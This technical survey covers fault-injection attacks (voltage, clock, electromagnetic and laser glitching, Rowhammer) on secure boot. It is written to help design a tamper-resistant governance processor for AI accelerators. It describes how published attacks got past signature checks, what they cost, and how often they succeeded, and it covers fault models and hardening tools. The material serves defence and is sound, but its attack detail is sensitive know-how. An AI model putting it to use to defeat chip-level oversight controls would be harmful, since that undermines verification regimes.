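A clock attack makes one clock period too short. If the next tick arrives after 0.8 ns but the signal path needs 0.85 ns, the register may store a wrong value even though the voltage is normal. Liu and colleagues treat voltage and clock glitching as functionally the same because the two produced identical faults in experiments.

An attacker can insert an early clock tick in a single chosen cycle, but the tick reaches every circuit that uses that clock. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that precisely timed clock glitches were 100% reproducible on chips that researchers had studied thoroughly. A cruder method with a randomly varying clock succeeded up to 75% of the time. They do not give the number of attempts for either figure.

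These methods need a clock that enters the chip from outside. Fast modern chips usually generate their own clock with a phase-locked loop, a circuit that produces a fast clock from a slower reference signal. The loop responds gradually to changes in the reference, so one early tick from outside has little effect on the fast clock.

The protection may be missing at start-up, however. Bittner and colleagues explain that phase-locked loops need time to settle, and that processors can run code before switching to them. A boot ROM that runs directly from an external clock during this time is exposed. A governance processor could avoid the problem by starting from an on-chip oscillator.

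Other external signals need the same scrutiny. Bittner and colleagues describe how hackers used a very short reset signal, which only partly reset the processor in Microsoft's Xbox 360, to get past the signature check on the console's second-stage boot code.

### Electromagnetic attacks

In an electromagnetic attack, the attacker sends a pulse of current through a small coil held just above the chip. The pulse creates a rapidly changing magnetic field, which induces voltages in the chip's wiring. These voltages may delay signals enough to violate the timing condition, or disturb registers as they store a value. According to Liu and colleagues, experiments suggest that both can happen in the same attack.

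The electromagnetic field affects the area near the coil, so it is more selective than a voltage dip, though it normally cannot target a single bit. The attack also needs no electrical connection. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of electromagnetic attacks on neural networks in embedded chips, notes that the pulses can work through a closed package but are more precise when the attacker opens it. Metal is a bigger obstacle because it shields the chip.

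In *EM-Fault It Yourself*, Kühnapfel, Buhren and colleagues (2022) attacked the secure processor in an AMD Ryzen desktop chip. They first removed the metal heat spreader and the solder beneath it, because both blocked the electromagnetic field. Then they moved a coil across the whole chip while the secure processor ran a simple counting program. A complete scan took about 25 hours, and at first they saw no faults with any of their four coils.

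Faults appeared only after Kühnapfel and colleagues had lowered the supply voltage close to the minimum at which the chip still worked. This fits the timing condition. A lower voltage leaves less spare time on each path, so a smaller disturbance is enough to violate the condition. The attack was therefore partly a voltage attack and needed similar access to the power supply. The researchers suggest that a stronger pulse might make the lower voltage unnecessary, but they didn't test this.

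The faults occurred over most of the chip's surface, so the scan did not reveal where the secure processor was. The researchers still bypassed the check on AMD's public key that Buhren and Krachenfels had defeated with voltage glitches. Their equipment cost about €7,000, and they estimated that a comparable commercial system would cost more than €20,000. Liu and colleagues give a range from $4,000 to over $10,000.

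### Laser attacks

When silicon absorbs light of a suitable wavelength, the light frees electric charge. A laser focused on a transistor can therefore produce a current that briefly switches it or changes the value in a memory cell. The fault doesn't require a slow path or a value that is about to change. The attacker can aim at a small area and fire at a particular moment.

To reach the transistors with a laser, an attacker has to open the chip's package, which takes skill and can destroy the chip. On processors, he usually works from the back, because layers of metal wiring cover the front. Liu and colleagues estimate that the equipment costs from $500 to more than $50,000. The first published attack of this kind, in 2002, used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer, but the faults it caused were random.

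Lasers have defeated chips that manufacturers sell specifically for security. *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) describes attacks on three versions of a Microchip part for storing secrets. One laser fault was enough to break the oldest version, and the next took two. Microchip then added countermeasures, but Hériveaux found three more vulnerabilities. All the versions used the same silicon and differed only in their ROM code, so they all kept the memory that Hériveaux considers the circuit's weakness. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux used two laser faults against an Analog Devices chip that manufacturers often use for secure boot.

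These results are a reason to doubt any design that assumes an attacker can cause only one fault per run. They come from specialists at Ledger, which sells hardware wallets (devices that store cryptocurrency keys), but a state that wanted to evade a treaty could probably hire people with similar skills.

Lasers are less able to target single bits on chips with smaller transistors. Liu and colleagues cite experiments that changed single bits or bytes in an old 350-nanometre chip in 2010 and, with some difficulty, individual bits in a 45-nanometre chip in 2016. (These lengths name generations of manufacturing processes, and newer generations have smaller numbers.) The infrared light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of about a micrometre, and a lens cannot focus it to a spot much smaller than that. On the newest chips, a spot that size covers dozens of memory cells. A laser could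 still cause faults there, but changing one chosen bit would be much harder.

### Faults caused from software

Software can cause faults without any equipment near the chip. In undervolting attacks such as Plundervolt (2020), privileged software lowers the processor's voltage, which causes the timing failures described above. Rowhammer, first described in 2014, works on DRAM, the usual main memory of a computer. A program repeatedly reads one row of memory cells until cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. Liu and colleagues report that as few as 139,000 reads have been enough. GPU memory is also DRAM, so a program on the GPU can cause the same leakage there. Unlike with physical glitching, a manufacturer can respond to software undervolting with an update that blocks the voltage-control interface. Buhren and Krachenfels describe an attack on Intel processors, VoltPillager, that still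 worked after such a change because the attackers had attached wires to the voltage regulator.

### Published success rates

The table gives results for which researchers published both a rate and the number of attempts. The figures for AMD's EPYC server chips come from Buhren and Krachenfels, and those for the Ryzen chip from Kühnapfel and colleagues. The Arm Cortex-A9 result comes from Heydemann's course slides, *Fault attacks and software security*, which report work that Niek Timmers and Cristofaro Mune published in 2017. They used voltage glitches to take full control of a Linux system, on average once every five minutes over 21 hours.

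| Target | Method | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC, Zen 1 | Voltage | 18,309 | 36 | 0.20% |
| AMD EPYC, Zen 2 | Voltage | 3,467 | 6 | 0.17% |
| AMD EPYC, Zen 3 | Voltage | 4,653 | 6 | 0.13% |
| AMD Ryzen, Zen+ | Voltage | 20,000 | 98 | 0.49% |
| AMD Ryzen, Zen+ | Electromagnetic, at reduced voltage | 10,000 | 2,206 | 22.06% |
| Arm Cortex-A9 | Voltage | 18,968 | About 250 | 1.3% |

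The EPYC figures are too uncertain to rank the chips. Newer generations seem to resist glitching slightly better, but six successes are too few to establish that. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for the Zen 3 chip could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.28%, a range that includes the measured rates for the other two. The successes were also spread unevenly over time, which makes the figures even less certain.

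The rates also depend on which attempts the researchers counted. The EPYC figures cover only the tuned attack. Including the search that led up to it, the Zen 3 total was 486,695 attempts and 170 successes, a rate of 0.035%. An owner attacking his first chip has to do that search, but he may be able to skip much of it on later chips of the same model.

Kühnapfel and colleagues found four moments at which an electromagnetic pulse could defeat AMD's key check. The success rates ranged from 0.68% to 22.06% on the same chip with the same equipment. A team that had found only the least effective moment would have reported a rate 32 times lower than a team that had found the most effective one.

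Studies also define success differently. Some count any wrong output, while others require getting past a key check or taking over a running Linux system. Liu and colleagues give success rates of 1.4% for voltage and clock glitching, about 2% for electromagnetic attacks and about 100% for lasers, but these come from separate experiments on different chips. The Ryzen result is a better comparison of voltage and electromagnetic attacks because the same team tried both on the same chip, although a reduced voltage helped the electromagnetic attack.

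For a defender, the expected time to a successful fault is usually more informative than the success rate. If each attempt takes c seconds and succeeds with probability p, the attacker waits c/p seconds on average. Bittner and colleagues point out that a glitch with a 1% success rate is better for the attacker than one with a 10% rate if the attacker can try the 1% glitch hundreds of times per second and the 10% glitch only three times. At 200 attempts per second, the 1% glitch succeeds about twice a second, while the 10% glitch succeeds about once every three seconds.

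The EPYC board could be reset only about once every three seconds, which limited the attackers to roughly 1,100 attempts per hour. A governance processor that enforced a longer delay after a failed start would slow attackers further, if a glitch could not remove the delay.

### From microcontrollers to AI chips

Much of the early research used microcontrollers, the small, slow processors that control appliances and smart cards. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 50 papers and explains why precise attacks are harder on phone chips. Phone processors run at over a gigahertz, have several cores, and work on many instructions at once, so a single disturbance can last for many clock cycles and overlap with a lot of unrelated work.

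This complexity offers less protection during start-up. The AMD and Tegra attacks each targeted a small processor while it ran its boot ROM, before the main cores had started. At that stage the chip runs a short program in nearly the same order each time, much like a microcontroller. A governance processor would probably start the same way, even if it sat beside an accelerator with billions of transistors and thousands of parallel operations.

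Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an electromagnetic attack on the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a phone chip that TSMC makes on a 4-nanometre process related to the one used for NVIDIA's H100. The researchers disturbed the check that decides which parts of memory a diagnostic function in the boot ROM may use. One early fault unexpectedly made the chip send them the entire contents of its boot ROM and working memory. They used that information to develop a second attack, which let them run their own code at the highest privilege level.

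Ledger reports a success rate between 0.1% and 1%, with about one attempt per second, so the average wait would be between two and 17 minutes. The work took about three months, from February to early May 2025. Ledger did not publish the total number of attempts, and it benefits commercially when people distrust the security of phones. However, MediaTek did not dispute the result, replying that electromagnetic attacks were out of scope for this chip, which it had designed for consumer products and had not specifically hardened against such attacks.

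The attack shows that small transistors alone do not prevent useful faults. This result may not apply to a data-centre accelerator, which has a different power supply, package and cooling system. Each of these could make an attack harder, though none clearly rules it out.

**Power domains.** Large chips have many supply lines, and an attacker has to find the one that feeds the target processor. Bittner and colleagues found three main lines on the Tegra X2 and correctly inferred that the first to switch on supplied the boot processor. Separate domains can also help an attacker, because he can disturb the security processor without crashing the rest of the chip. A governance processor that shared a supply with the accelerator's main circuits might be harder to glitch, because that supply carries very large currents and has a lot of capacitance to smooth its voltage. But the accelerator's sudden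 changes in power use would then reach the governance processor too.

**Regulation on the chip.** The owner can tamper with a voltage regulator that sits on the circuit board. Buhren and Krachenfels argue that authenticating the commands to the regulator wouldn't help much, because an attacker could alter its output or replace it. Moving the regulator onto the chip would remove the easiest way to cause a voltage dip. They warn, as do Bittner and colleagues, that attackers could still use electromagnetic pulses.

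A data-centre accelerator sits under a heavy heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate. The metal would block the coil used in an electromagnetic attack, and removing it could make the chip overheat under load. An attack at start-up may avoid the overheating, because the main circuits are doing little work then. Kühnapfel and colleagues removed the heat spreader from their Ryzen chip and still ran it for tens of thousands of attempts. The heat sink or plate doesn't hinder an attack through the power supply, and Buhren and Krachenfels glitched large server processors without opening their packages.

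Given this evidence, a designer should assume that voltage and electromagnetic attacks will work on a governance processor made with the latest process unless tests on the actual chip show otherwise. It is less clear how precise a laser would be, because Liu and colleagues cite single-bit results only down to 45 nanometres. The tamper-protected enclosure in the flexHEG proposals could add the most protection against coils and lasers, which have to get close to the silicon. It would help against voltage attacks only if it also enclosed the regulator and the last stretch of the supply line.

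### The four methods compared

The costs below are Liu and colleagues' estimates for equipment and leave out the attacker's time, training and ruined chips.

| | Voltage | Clock | Electromagnetic | Laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it disturbs | Supply voltage, so signals arrive late | Clock period, so registers store values too early | Voltages in nearby wiring, through a magnetic field | Charge in transistors, through light |
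| Area affected | A whole power domain | Everything on the same clock | A region near the coil | A tiny spot, down to one bit on older chips |
| Control over timing | Good, but capacitors blunt the dip | Down to one clock cycle | Good | Very good |
| Access needed | Supply wiring or regulator | External clock signal | Close to the chip, often with metal parts removed | Exposed silicon, usually from the back |
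| Equipment cost | $50–600 | $50–600 | $4,000 to over $10,000 | $500 to over $50,000 |
| Main limits | Crashes; smoothing of the supply | Clocks generated on the chip | Metal shielding; a long search for the right place and moment | Damage while opening the package; very small transistors |

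## Choosing a fault model

The ISA doesn't describe voltage or magnetic fields, so a proof about machine code can't use "the owner briefly lowers the supply voltage" as an assumption. Somebody first has to work out what the voltage drop does to the program. The result is a fault model, a precise statement of which faults an attacker can cause, how many, where and when. The designer can then add those faults to the semantics and check whether the theorem still holds.

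### From a disturbed circuit to a wrong instruction

A disturbance on the chip doesn't always reach the software. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2020) traces how it can. The disturbance first causes a brief wrong voltage. If a register or memory cell captures it, the processor holds one or more wrong bits. These affect the program only when an instruction uses the affected part of the processor, and the effect depends on the instruction. One wrong bit in the arithmetic circuit makes one bit of an addition's result wrong. If a load instruction uses the same circuit to calculate an address, the processor reads from the wrong address, and any number of bits in the loaded value may be wrong.

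Researchers can rarely observe a fault directly inside a commercial chip, so they infer it from its results. Moro, Dehbaoui and colleagues (2013), in *Electromagnetic fault injection*, aimed pulses at an Arm Cortex-M3 microcontroller while it ran a few known instructions, then read out its registers. They also simulated the same code many times, replacing the target instruction with a different one each time. If a replacement produced the same register values as the experiment, it could explain the fault. If none did, they concluded that the fault had changed data rather than the instruction.

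The pulses changed both instructions and the data the chip loaded. In one test, an instruction that does nothing became one that wrote a register to memory. In another, the chip tried to load a fixed number 10,000 times under the same pulse settings. It loaded the right number 60.1% of the time, one particular wrong number 27.4% of the time and a second wrong number 12.3% of the time. Stronger pulses set more of the number's bits to 1, until all 32 were 1.

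Several replacement instructions can often explain the same result, so researchers may not learn which one the processor executed. The pulses affected only instructions and data arriving from flash memory, which responds more slowly than the chip's working memory. A fault model inferred from code run from flash may therefore not fit a governance processor that boots from ROM.

### Five common models

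The last column below refers to the four-line signature check, in which line 2 should jump to the stop when `ok` is 0.

| Model | What the fault does | Possible effect on the signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction skip | One instruction does nothing | The branch on line 2 has no effect, so the owner's image runs |
| Altered instruction | The processor executes a different instruction from the one in memory | The branch becomes an addition, or a jump to line 3 |
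| Register or memory bit flip | A stored or loaded value changes | `ok` changes from 0 to 1 |
| Wrong branch | A conditional branch goes the wrong way | Line 2 continues to line 3 although `ok` is 0 |
| Repeated or lost fetch | The processor runs some earlier instructions again and misses the next ones | The whole decision disappears |

Researchers have caused instruction skips on many chips. In *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014), Moro, Heydemann and colleagues cite skips from clock glitches on an 8-bit microcontroller and from voltage glitches on a 32-bit Arm processor. They point out that a skip is a special case of an altered instruction, because altering an instruction so that it changes nothing the program uses has the same effect as skipping it.

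In 2014, some researchers considered it very hard to control what a faulted instruction turned into, and they knew of no practical attack that did so. That view is now out of date, as Liu and colleagues cite laser experiments from 2020 in which attackers could control the replacement. Colombier and colleagues (2018) had already used a laser to corrupt instructions as they were read from flash memory. The copy in flash stayed intact, so inspecting the stored program afterwards would not have revealed the attack.

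The experiment of Moro, Dehbaoui and colleagues also supports the bit-flip model. *Precise Spatio-Temporal Electromagnetic Fault Injections on Data Transfers* supports it too, and reports electromagnetic pulses that set or cleared up to 128 bits of data in transit, with a precision of one byte, without disturbing the running code. The term "bit flip" can understate how many bits change. If a designer represents "reject" by 32 zeros and "accept" by 32 ones, no single flipped bit can turn one into the other, but the strongest pulses in the Cortex-M3 experiment produced exactly the value that means "accept".

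The wrong-branch model has less direct support. *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers would find it extremely difficult to deliberately invert a comparison's result, and that in practice the processor usually skips a jump. *Future Result Capture* (Boulifa, Chehab and colleagues, 2026) reports such skipped jumps on a commercial RISC-V chip and notes that they could look like an inverted test from outside. The model therefore describes a real effect, even if its account of the cause is wrong.

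*High Precision Fault Injections on the Instruction Cache of ARMv7-M Architectures* (Rivière, Najm and colleagues, 2015) provides evidence for lost fetches. The Arm Cortex-M4 chip it tested fetched 128 bits at a time, enough for four 32-bit instructions, into a small buffer. An electromagnetic pulse stopped the buffer from loading the next four instructions. The processor executed the old four again while its program counter advanced as usual, so it never executed the four it had missed. After tuning, the attack had this effect in up to 96% of attempts.

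### What each level of description leaves out

A designer can describe the same fault at several levels of detail.

| Level | A typical fault | What a model at this level can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A variable changes, or a condition gives the wrong answer | Skipped machine instructions, corrupted registers, jumps that the compiler added |
| ISA | One instruction does nothing, or a register changes | One disturbance that hits several instructions at different stages of execution |
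| Pipeline | An instruction stores another instruction's result | Which signals arrived late, and why |
| Gates | A register stores a bit before the right value arrives | The strength and position of the physical disturbance |

Zhou and colleagues give an example of a fault that is not visible in source code. When a program contains an `if` with an `else`, the compiler usually ends the first alternative with an unconditional jump past the second, which does not appear in the source. If a glitch skips this jump, the processor executes both alternatives one after the other. Their small program satisfies its security condition whichever alternative runs, so it is safe under the wrong-branch model, but it violates the condition when both run.

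ISA-level models can express that skip. They are popular because they are simple and don't depend on the attacker's equipment. However, they treat each instruction as an indivisible step. A real processor has a pipeline, so it fetches one instruction while it decodes the previous one, executes the one before that and stores the result of an even earlier one.

Boulifa and colleagues glitched the clock and supply voltage of a SiFive chip with a five-stage pipeline, and repeatedly made an instruction store the result of the instruction after it. The glitch also skipped or corrupted some of the following instructions, so one glitch could affect up to seven instructions in a row, and more when the code contained a division. A second chip of the same model behaved the same way.

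Boulifa and colleagues applied the fault to a program that checks a PIN. The program first stores the address of the PIN the user entered, then the address of the correct PIN. If the first instruction captures the second one's result, the program compares the correct PIN with itself and accepts. A boot ROM that compares the hash of a key with a trusted hash could fail the same way. Boulifa and colleagues do not report how often the attack on the PIN check succeeds. Their explanation of the fault is a hypothesis, because SiFive has not published the pipeline's details.

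Gate-level models are closer to the physics. *Revisiting Fault Adversary Models* (Richter-Brockmann, Sasdrich and Güneysu, 2022) connects each method of attack to its effect on circuits. It cites a 2018 laser attack on an encryption circuit in a 28-nanometre chip. It also explains that an electromagnetic pulse can pull down a register's clock and data signals together, and that the register stores a wrong bit if the clock recovers first.

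Simulating every gate while a program runs takes far more work than simulating its instructions. *CRAFT* (2025) simulates clock glitches on a RISC-V design before manufacture and follows the resulting faults from the circuit through the pipeline to the software. A company that designs its own governance processor can do this, but one that buys a finished processor may not have the necessary circuit description.

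### Defining k-fault security

Ducousso, Bardin and Potet (2023), in *Adversarial Reachability for Program-level Security Analysis*, describe an attacker by his goal, the faults he can cause, and how many he can cause in one run. A program is secure against him if no run within that limit reaches his goal. The definition of k-fault security also allows the program to stop safely.

Let P be the program, M the fault model, S the set of possible starting states and φ the security property. Let Runs(P, s, M) be all runs of P from state s in which each step either follows the ISA or is a fault that M allows. Then P is k-fault secure if

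For every s in S and every run r in Runs(P, s, M) with at most k faults, φ holds for r or the device stops safely in r.

The set of starting states, S, must cover any image the owner might supply, any content of rewritable memory, and any register whose initial value the ISA leaves undefined, such as the trap-vector register in the NVIDIA case. It must also cover the lasting effects of earlier attacks. For example, if a fault corrupts a stored usage counter, the next run starts with the corrupted value.

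The **every-run** definition covers every place, moment and effect that the fault model M allows, however unlikely. A fault that works once in a million attempts counts as much as one that works every time, which is appropriate when the owner has unlimited retries. But a program that fails the definition may still take years to attack.

One fault model allows **at most k faults** per run. With k = 0, it covers only fault-free runs, as an ordinary proof does. A run normally lasts from one reset to the next, so the owner gets k new faults with each reset. A limit per decision may be more realistic for a processor that runs for weeks between resets.

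**The property holds or the device stops safely.** A stopped processor can't start an unsigned image, so stopping already satisfies a property that only forbids actions. Allowing a safe stop matters when the property also requires something to happen, such as a usage counter going up after each job. A crash counts as a safe stop only if the accelerator stops as well.

Published attacks suggest setting k to at least 2, since Ledger's researchers have broken security chips with two laser faults. *A tool assisted methodology to harden programs against multi-faults injections* (Boespflug, Bouguern and colleagues, 2023) likewise says that applications must now withstand several faults. *Software-Based Fault Injection Countermeasures (Part 2/3)* (Boone and Khan, 2021) recommends "double glitch resistance", meaning that code should stay secure when the processor skips or wrongly evaluates any two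 instructions.

Allowing more faults per run makes the analysis harder. If a run has 1,000 steps and one possible fault at each, there are 1,000 ways to place one fault, 499,500 ways to place two and about 166 million ways to place three. Ducousso and colleagues tried a conventional tool on a short PIN check. It explored 166 paths for one fault and 2,994 for two, but with more than four faults it hadn't finished after 12 hours. Their method explored nine paths for any number of faults up to ten, but it can't yet handle skipped or altered instructions.

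The designer also has to define what counts as one fault. The pulse that made the Cortex-M4 lose four instructions is a single fault if M includes lost fetches. If M contains only single skips, it takes k = 4 to cover the lost instructions, and no larger k would cover the four that the processor repeated, because M doesn't include repeated instructions.

### One signature check under three models

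Suppose the owner supplies an image with an invalid signature and can cause one fault. To keep the example short, assume that `verify` works correctly unless the fault skips the whole call. One skip, one wrong branch or one bit flip is enough to defeat the original check. This second version protects against skips:

```
1   ok = 0
2   ok = verify(image, signature, key)
3   if ok = 1, go to line 6
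4   stop
5   stop
6   run image
```

If the owner skips the call to `verify`, `ok` keeps the value 0 from line 1. If he skips the branch, the processor stops. Line 5 is a second `stop`, without which he could skip the first and continue to the image. With k = 2 he can skip both, so this version is secure only for k = 1. The processor still reaches line 6 if the branch goes the wrong way or a bit flips in `ok`.

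The third version tests `ok` twice:

```
1   ok = 0
2   ok = verify(image, signature, key)
3   if ok = 1, go to line 5
4   stop
5   if ok = 1, go to line 7
6   stop
7   run image
```

Line 5 catches the error if line 3 takes the wrong branch or the owner skips line 4. But both tests read the same copy of `ok`, so a single bit flip before line 3 defeats them.

| Version | One skip | One wrong branch | One bit flip |
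|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Image runs | Image runs | Image runs |
| Second | Stops | Image runs | Image runs |
| Third | Stops | Stops | Image runs |

A supplier could truthfully describe the third version as proved secure against instruction skips. The claim would be of little use if the owner's equipment changes data more easily than instructions. It also wouldn't cover a lost fetch. If lines 3 to 6 were four instructions fetched together, losing that fetch would take the processor to line 7, unless the instructions the processor repeated disrupted the attack.

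### One glitch against duplicated instructions

A common protection is to execute an important instruction twice and compare the results. The program might load a value into register A, load the same value into register B, compare them, and branch to an alarm if they differ. This is secure under a model that allows only one fault, affecting one instruction, because a fault in either load makes the values differ, and a fault in the comparison or the branch leaves both values correct. The attacker seems to need two faults to get a wrong value past the alarm.

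Yuce, Ghalaty and colleagues (2016), in *Software Fault Resistance is Futile*, needed only one glitch. They used a processor with a seven-stage pipeline. Schaumont, one of the researchers, explains in a blog post with the same title where the instructions are at one of the vulnerable moments:

| Pipeline stage | Instruction in that stage |
|---|---|
| Fetch | Branch to the alarm |
| Decode | Comparison |
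| Register access | None, because the processor is waiting |
| Execute | Second load |
| Memory access | First load |

A glitch at this moment can corrupt the first load and turn the branch into an instruction that does nothing, so register A holds a wrong value and the alarm is not triggered. The comparison and the second load can still run correctly because a glitch of the right strength corrupts only the slowest paths. The attacker therefore needs to know which instructions are most sensitive in each stage.

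The researchers confirmed this on a prototype processor in a reprogrammable chip. They report that the same strategy worked against triplicated instructions, parity checks (which detect some changed bits) and protections against skipped instructions. In one demonstration, they recovered eight bits of the key from an encryption program that used parity checks and duplication. A commercial chip would have different sensitive stages, so these results don't show how easy the attack would be on other chips.

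According to Schaumont, one of the protections he and his colleagues defeated was a formally proven one by Moro, Heydemann and colleagues. The proof assumed that an attacker could skip only one instruction, but the glitch affected two, so the proof, though correct, didn't apply. A year earlier, Rivière and colleagues had predicted that the lost instruction fetches they caused would also get past this protection, but they didn't test it.

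This argument is a problem for proofs whose fault model is too simple. A designer can respond by including the pipeline in the model, so that one fault means one glitch and all its effects on the instructions in progress. The designer can also change the hardware to detect such glitches. *From low-level fault modeling (of a pipeline attack) to a proven hardening scheme* (Michelland, Deleuze and Gonnord, 2024) does both, with a proof that covers attacks on the fetch stage.

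Another response is to separate the two copies so that they are never in the pipeline together. Boulifa and colleagues found that stopping the later skips and corruptions took at least four do-nothing instructions, placed shortly after the target. They suggest duplicating a critical instruction and adding four do-nothing instructions after it, but admit that the overhead would usually be unacceptable. It might be acceptable on a governance processor for the few lines that decide whether to accept an image.

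### How wide the model should be

If one fault model includes every fault in another, a program that is secure under the wider model is also secure under the narrower one. But software can't be secure under the widest possible model. If one fault can put any value in any register, the attacker can change the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, and send the processor straight to the line that runs the image. The processor then skips every check in the program, however the checks are arranged.

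An attacker who controls the program counter is a realistic concern, since *Electromagnetic fault injection against a System-on-Chip, toward new micro-architectural fault models* (2019) cites an attack that achieved this on an Arm processor. Protection against it has to come at least partly from hardware. Even when the fault model is less extreme, covering more faults adds instructions, slows execution and lengthens proofs.

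A narrow fault model lets a supplier prove more about code with less overhead, but the proof may not cover the attack that the owner uses. Zhou and colleagues consider only skipped jumps and exclude data corruption because it is harder for attackers to predict and control. That choice is reasonable for a tool that looks for likely weaknesses, but not for a governance processor, because pulses have changed loaded values repeatably and an owner can keep trying until he gets the value he needs.

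The best way to choose a fault model is to experiment on the processor itself. Dureuil, Potet and colleagues infer a fault model from the particular chip and the attacker's equipment, including how often each fault occurs. The designer can then require security against the faults that occur and concentrate hardware protection on those that software can't handle. The model still depends on how good the testers' equipment was, so it should include some faults they couldn't cause.

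Richter-Brockmann and colleagues complain that researchers often invent a new model along with each new protection, which makes the results hard to compare. A buyer can avoid some of this by writing the model into the requirement and asking every supplier to meet it. For a processor with a pipeline like SiFive's, the requirement might be:

> The processor never starts an image without a valid signature if the owner causes at most two glitches. This holds from any reset, with any firmware image and any content in rewritable memory. Each glitch may skip or repeat up to seven consecutive instructions, or flip one bit of a loaded value. Whenever the processor stops, the accelerator stops too.

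This is much more demanding than "resists voltage glitching", but it doesn't cover a fault that turns an instruction into a jump to the image, or a pulse that changes many bits at once. The supplier would have to deal with those in hardware, or show by testing the chip that the owner is very unlikely to cause them.

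## Finding vulnerable instructions and adding redundant checks

To meet a requirement like this one, a supplier has to find every place in the firmware where a permitted fault would let an unsigned image run. Most faults are useless to an attacker, and the dangerous ones are hard to spot by reading the code. Developers therefore search for them with a tool, add checks where it reports an attack, and search again, since the new checks may be incomplete and an attacker can glitch them too.

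### Simulating faults one at a time

A fault simulator runs the firmware on a software model of the processor:

1. It runs the program without faults and records every instruction.
2. It picks a fault from the fault model and a moment in the recorded run.
3. It runs the program again up to that moment, applies the fault and lets the program continue.
4. It records whether the program crashed, behaved normally or broke the security property, then returns to step 2 with another fault.

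To test the original four-line signature check, the simulator would supply an image with an invalid signature and skip each instruction in turn. The image would run when the simulator skipped the branch on line 2, so the tool would report that branch as vulnerable.

The number of runs grows quickly. If a program executes 1,000 instructions on a processor with 32 registers of 32 bits each, there are about a million ways to flip one register bit for each input. Choosing faults at random wastes most runs on bits that the program never uses again.

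*InjectV* (Lentini, Fardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that simulates a complete RISC-V computer and looks for promising moments to inject faults before injecting them. It can compare two fault-free runs, such as one with the right PIN and one with a wrong PIN, to find where they diverge. It also looks for conditional branches, registers that the program is about to read, and instructions that a few flipped bits would turn into ones useful to an attacker, such as "branch if equal" into "branch if not equal". Every run starts from a saved copy of the computer's state, so the tool doesn't have to repeat the start-up.

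InjectV was tested on VerifyPIN, a set of small C programs that check a PIN and have increasing amounts of protection. Each simulated fault corrupted a register or a word of memory. Of 46,067 guided faults, 48 either let the attacker in or restored his remaining attempts. The same number of random faults produced two successes. Each run took 30 seconds on average, so both sets together would take about 21 hours on the 37 processor cores.

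Lentini and colleagues conclude that guiding the search made it 24 times as efficient. Guidance clearly helped, but the random search succeeded only twice, so the true ratio could plausibly be below ten or well above a hundred. Their results for the protected programs are more worrying, because the number of successful attacks was similar in all versions. They suggest that many faults hit the final decision directly, bypassing the protections around it.

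### Following every path with symbols

A simulator tests one input at a time. Symbolic execution replaces inputs with symbols and works out which conditions lead to each path through the program. To include faults, a symbolic execution tool adds a switch for each possible fault and treats it as another unknown input.

In the signature check, let v be 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 if the owner skips the branch on line 2. The tool then analyses this program:

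```
1    ok = v
2a   if f = 1, go to line 3
2b   if ok = 0, go to line 4
3    run image
4    stop
```

Wherever the program can go two ways, the tool follows both and records the condition for each:

| Condition for this path | Faults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | 1 | Image runs |
| f = 0 and v = 0 | 0 | Stops |
| f = 0 and v = 1 | 0 | Image runs |

The three paths together cover every image the owner could supply. The tool then uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for a case in which the image runs even though v is 0. The path with f = 1 allows this, so the tool reports an attack with one fault. The last path requires v to be 1, so it can't produce such a case.

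The number of paths can double at each branch, and every fault switch adds more branches. Zhou and Wang's tool limits this growth by abandoning a path once it exceeds the permitted number of faults, or once the solver shows that earlier paths have already covered everything the path could do from that point.

Zhou and Wang tested 112 C programs of 24 to 733 lines, including eight versions of VerifyPIN. Their tool, which models faults as skipped branches, found violations in 90 programs, while an existing method based on wrong branches found them in 76. Fifteen programs had violations that only the new tool found, and one had a violation that only the existing method found. Zhou and Wang consider that one unrealistic, but they judged this from the code and didn't test it on a chip.

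The tool had up to 90 minutes per program on a desktop computer. Zhou and Wang plot the running times but don't list them. Dropping redundant paths usually made the search faster, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but made it notably slower on two programs with three or four faults because the solver took so long.

Their VerifyPIN results look better for the defender than those of Lentini and colleagues. The tool found attacks on only the first five of the eight versions when it could skip one branch, but on all eight when it could skip two. The added protection helped against one skipped branch but apparently did little against corrupted registers and memory.

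### Repairing the WooKey bootloader

Lazart, a tool from the University of Grenoble, uses symbolic execution to look for attacks that combine several faults. The user supplies C code, a fault model, a security property and a maximum number of faults. Lazart adds the fault switches to the compiler's intermediate code, a form between source code and machine code. KLEE, an existing symbolic-execution engine, then explores the result.

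*Combining Static Analysis and Dynamic Symbolic Execution in a Toolchain* (Lacombe, Feliot and colleagues, 2023) applies Lazart to the bootloader of WooKey, an encrypted USB storage device designed by France's national cybersecurity agency. Earlier evaluators had found that one fault could make the bootloader, which has about 3,200 lines of code, start outdated firmware, so the developers had repeated the tests in critical functions. A governance processor needs the same protection against outdated firmware.

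The new search still found 12 ways to start old firmware with one fault. Lacombe and colleagues considered six of them feasible and grouped these into two attacks. The other six needed unrealistic faults or gave the attacker nothing useful.

One attack exploited an assumption in the program's logic. WooKey stores two copies of its firmware so that an update can overwrite one while the other runs. If both copies are usable, the bootloader should choose the newer one. A fault in the test for this case made the program run the code meant for when only one copy was usable. That code checked that the second copy was usable and started it, even if it was older. Repeating this check would not have helped, because its result was correct. Lacombe and colleagues instead added a check that the other copy was unusable. The other attack targeted a test that the developers had forgotten to repeat.

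Lacombe and colleagues shortened the search by first using Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, to discard faults that could not affect the choice of firmware. This reduced the places to consider from 485 to 226, and testing each place separately reduced them to 45. The total time fell from 72 minutes to 14, and the search found the same 12 attack paths each time.

After the repairs, another search confirmed that a single fault was no longer enough for either attack, but two faults were. The two-fault search was much harder, and with the full fault model it took about 30 hours on a computing cluster and was still very incomplete. Limiting the faults to wrong branches cut the time to about an hour and a half on less powerful hardware.

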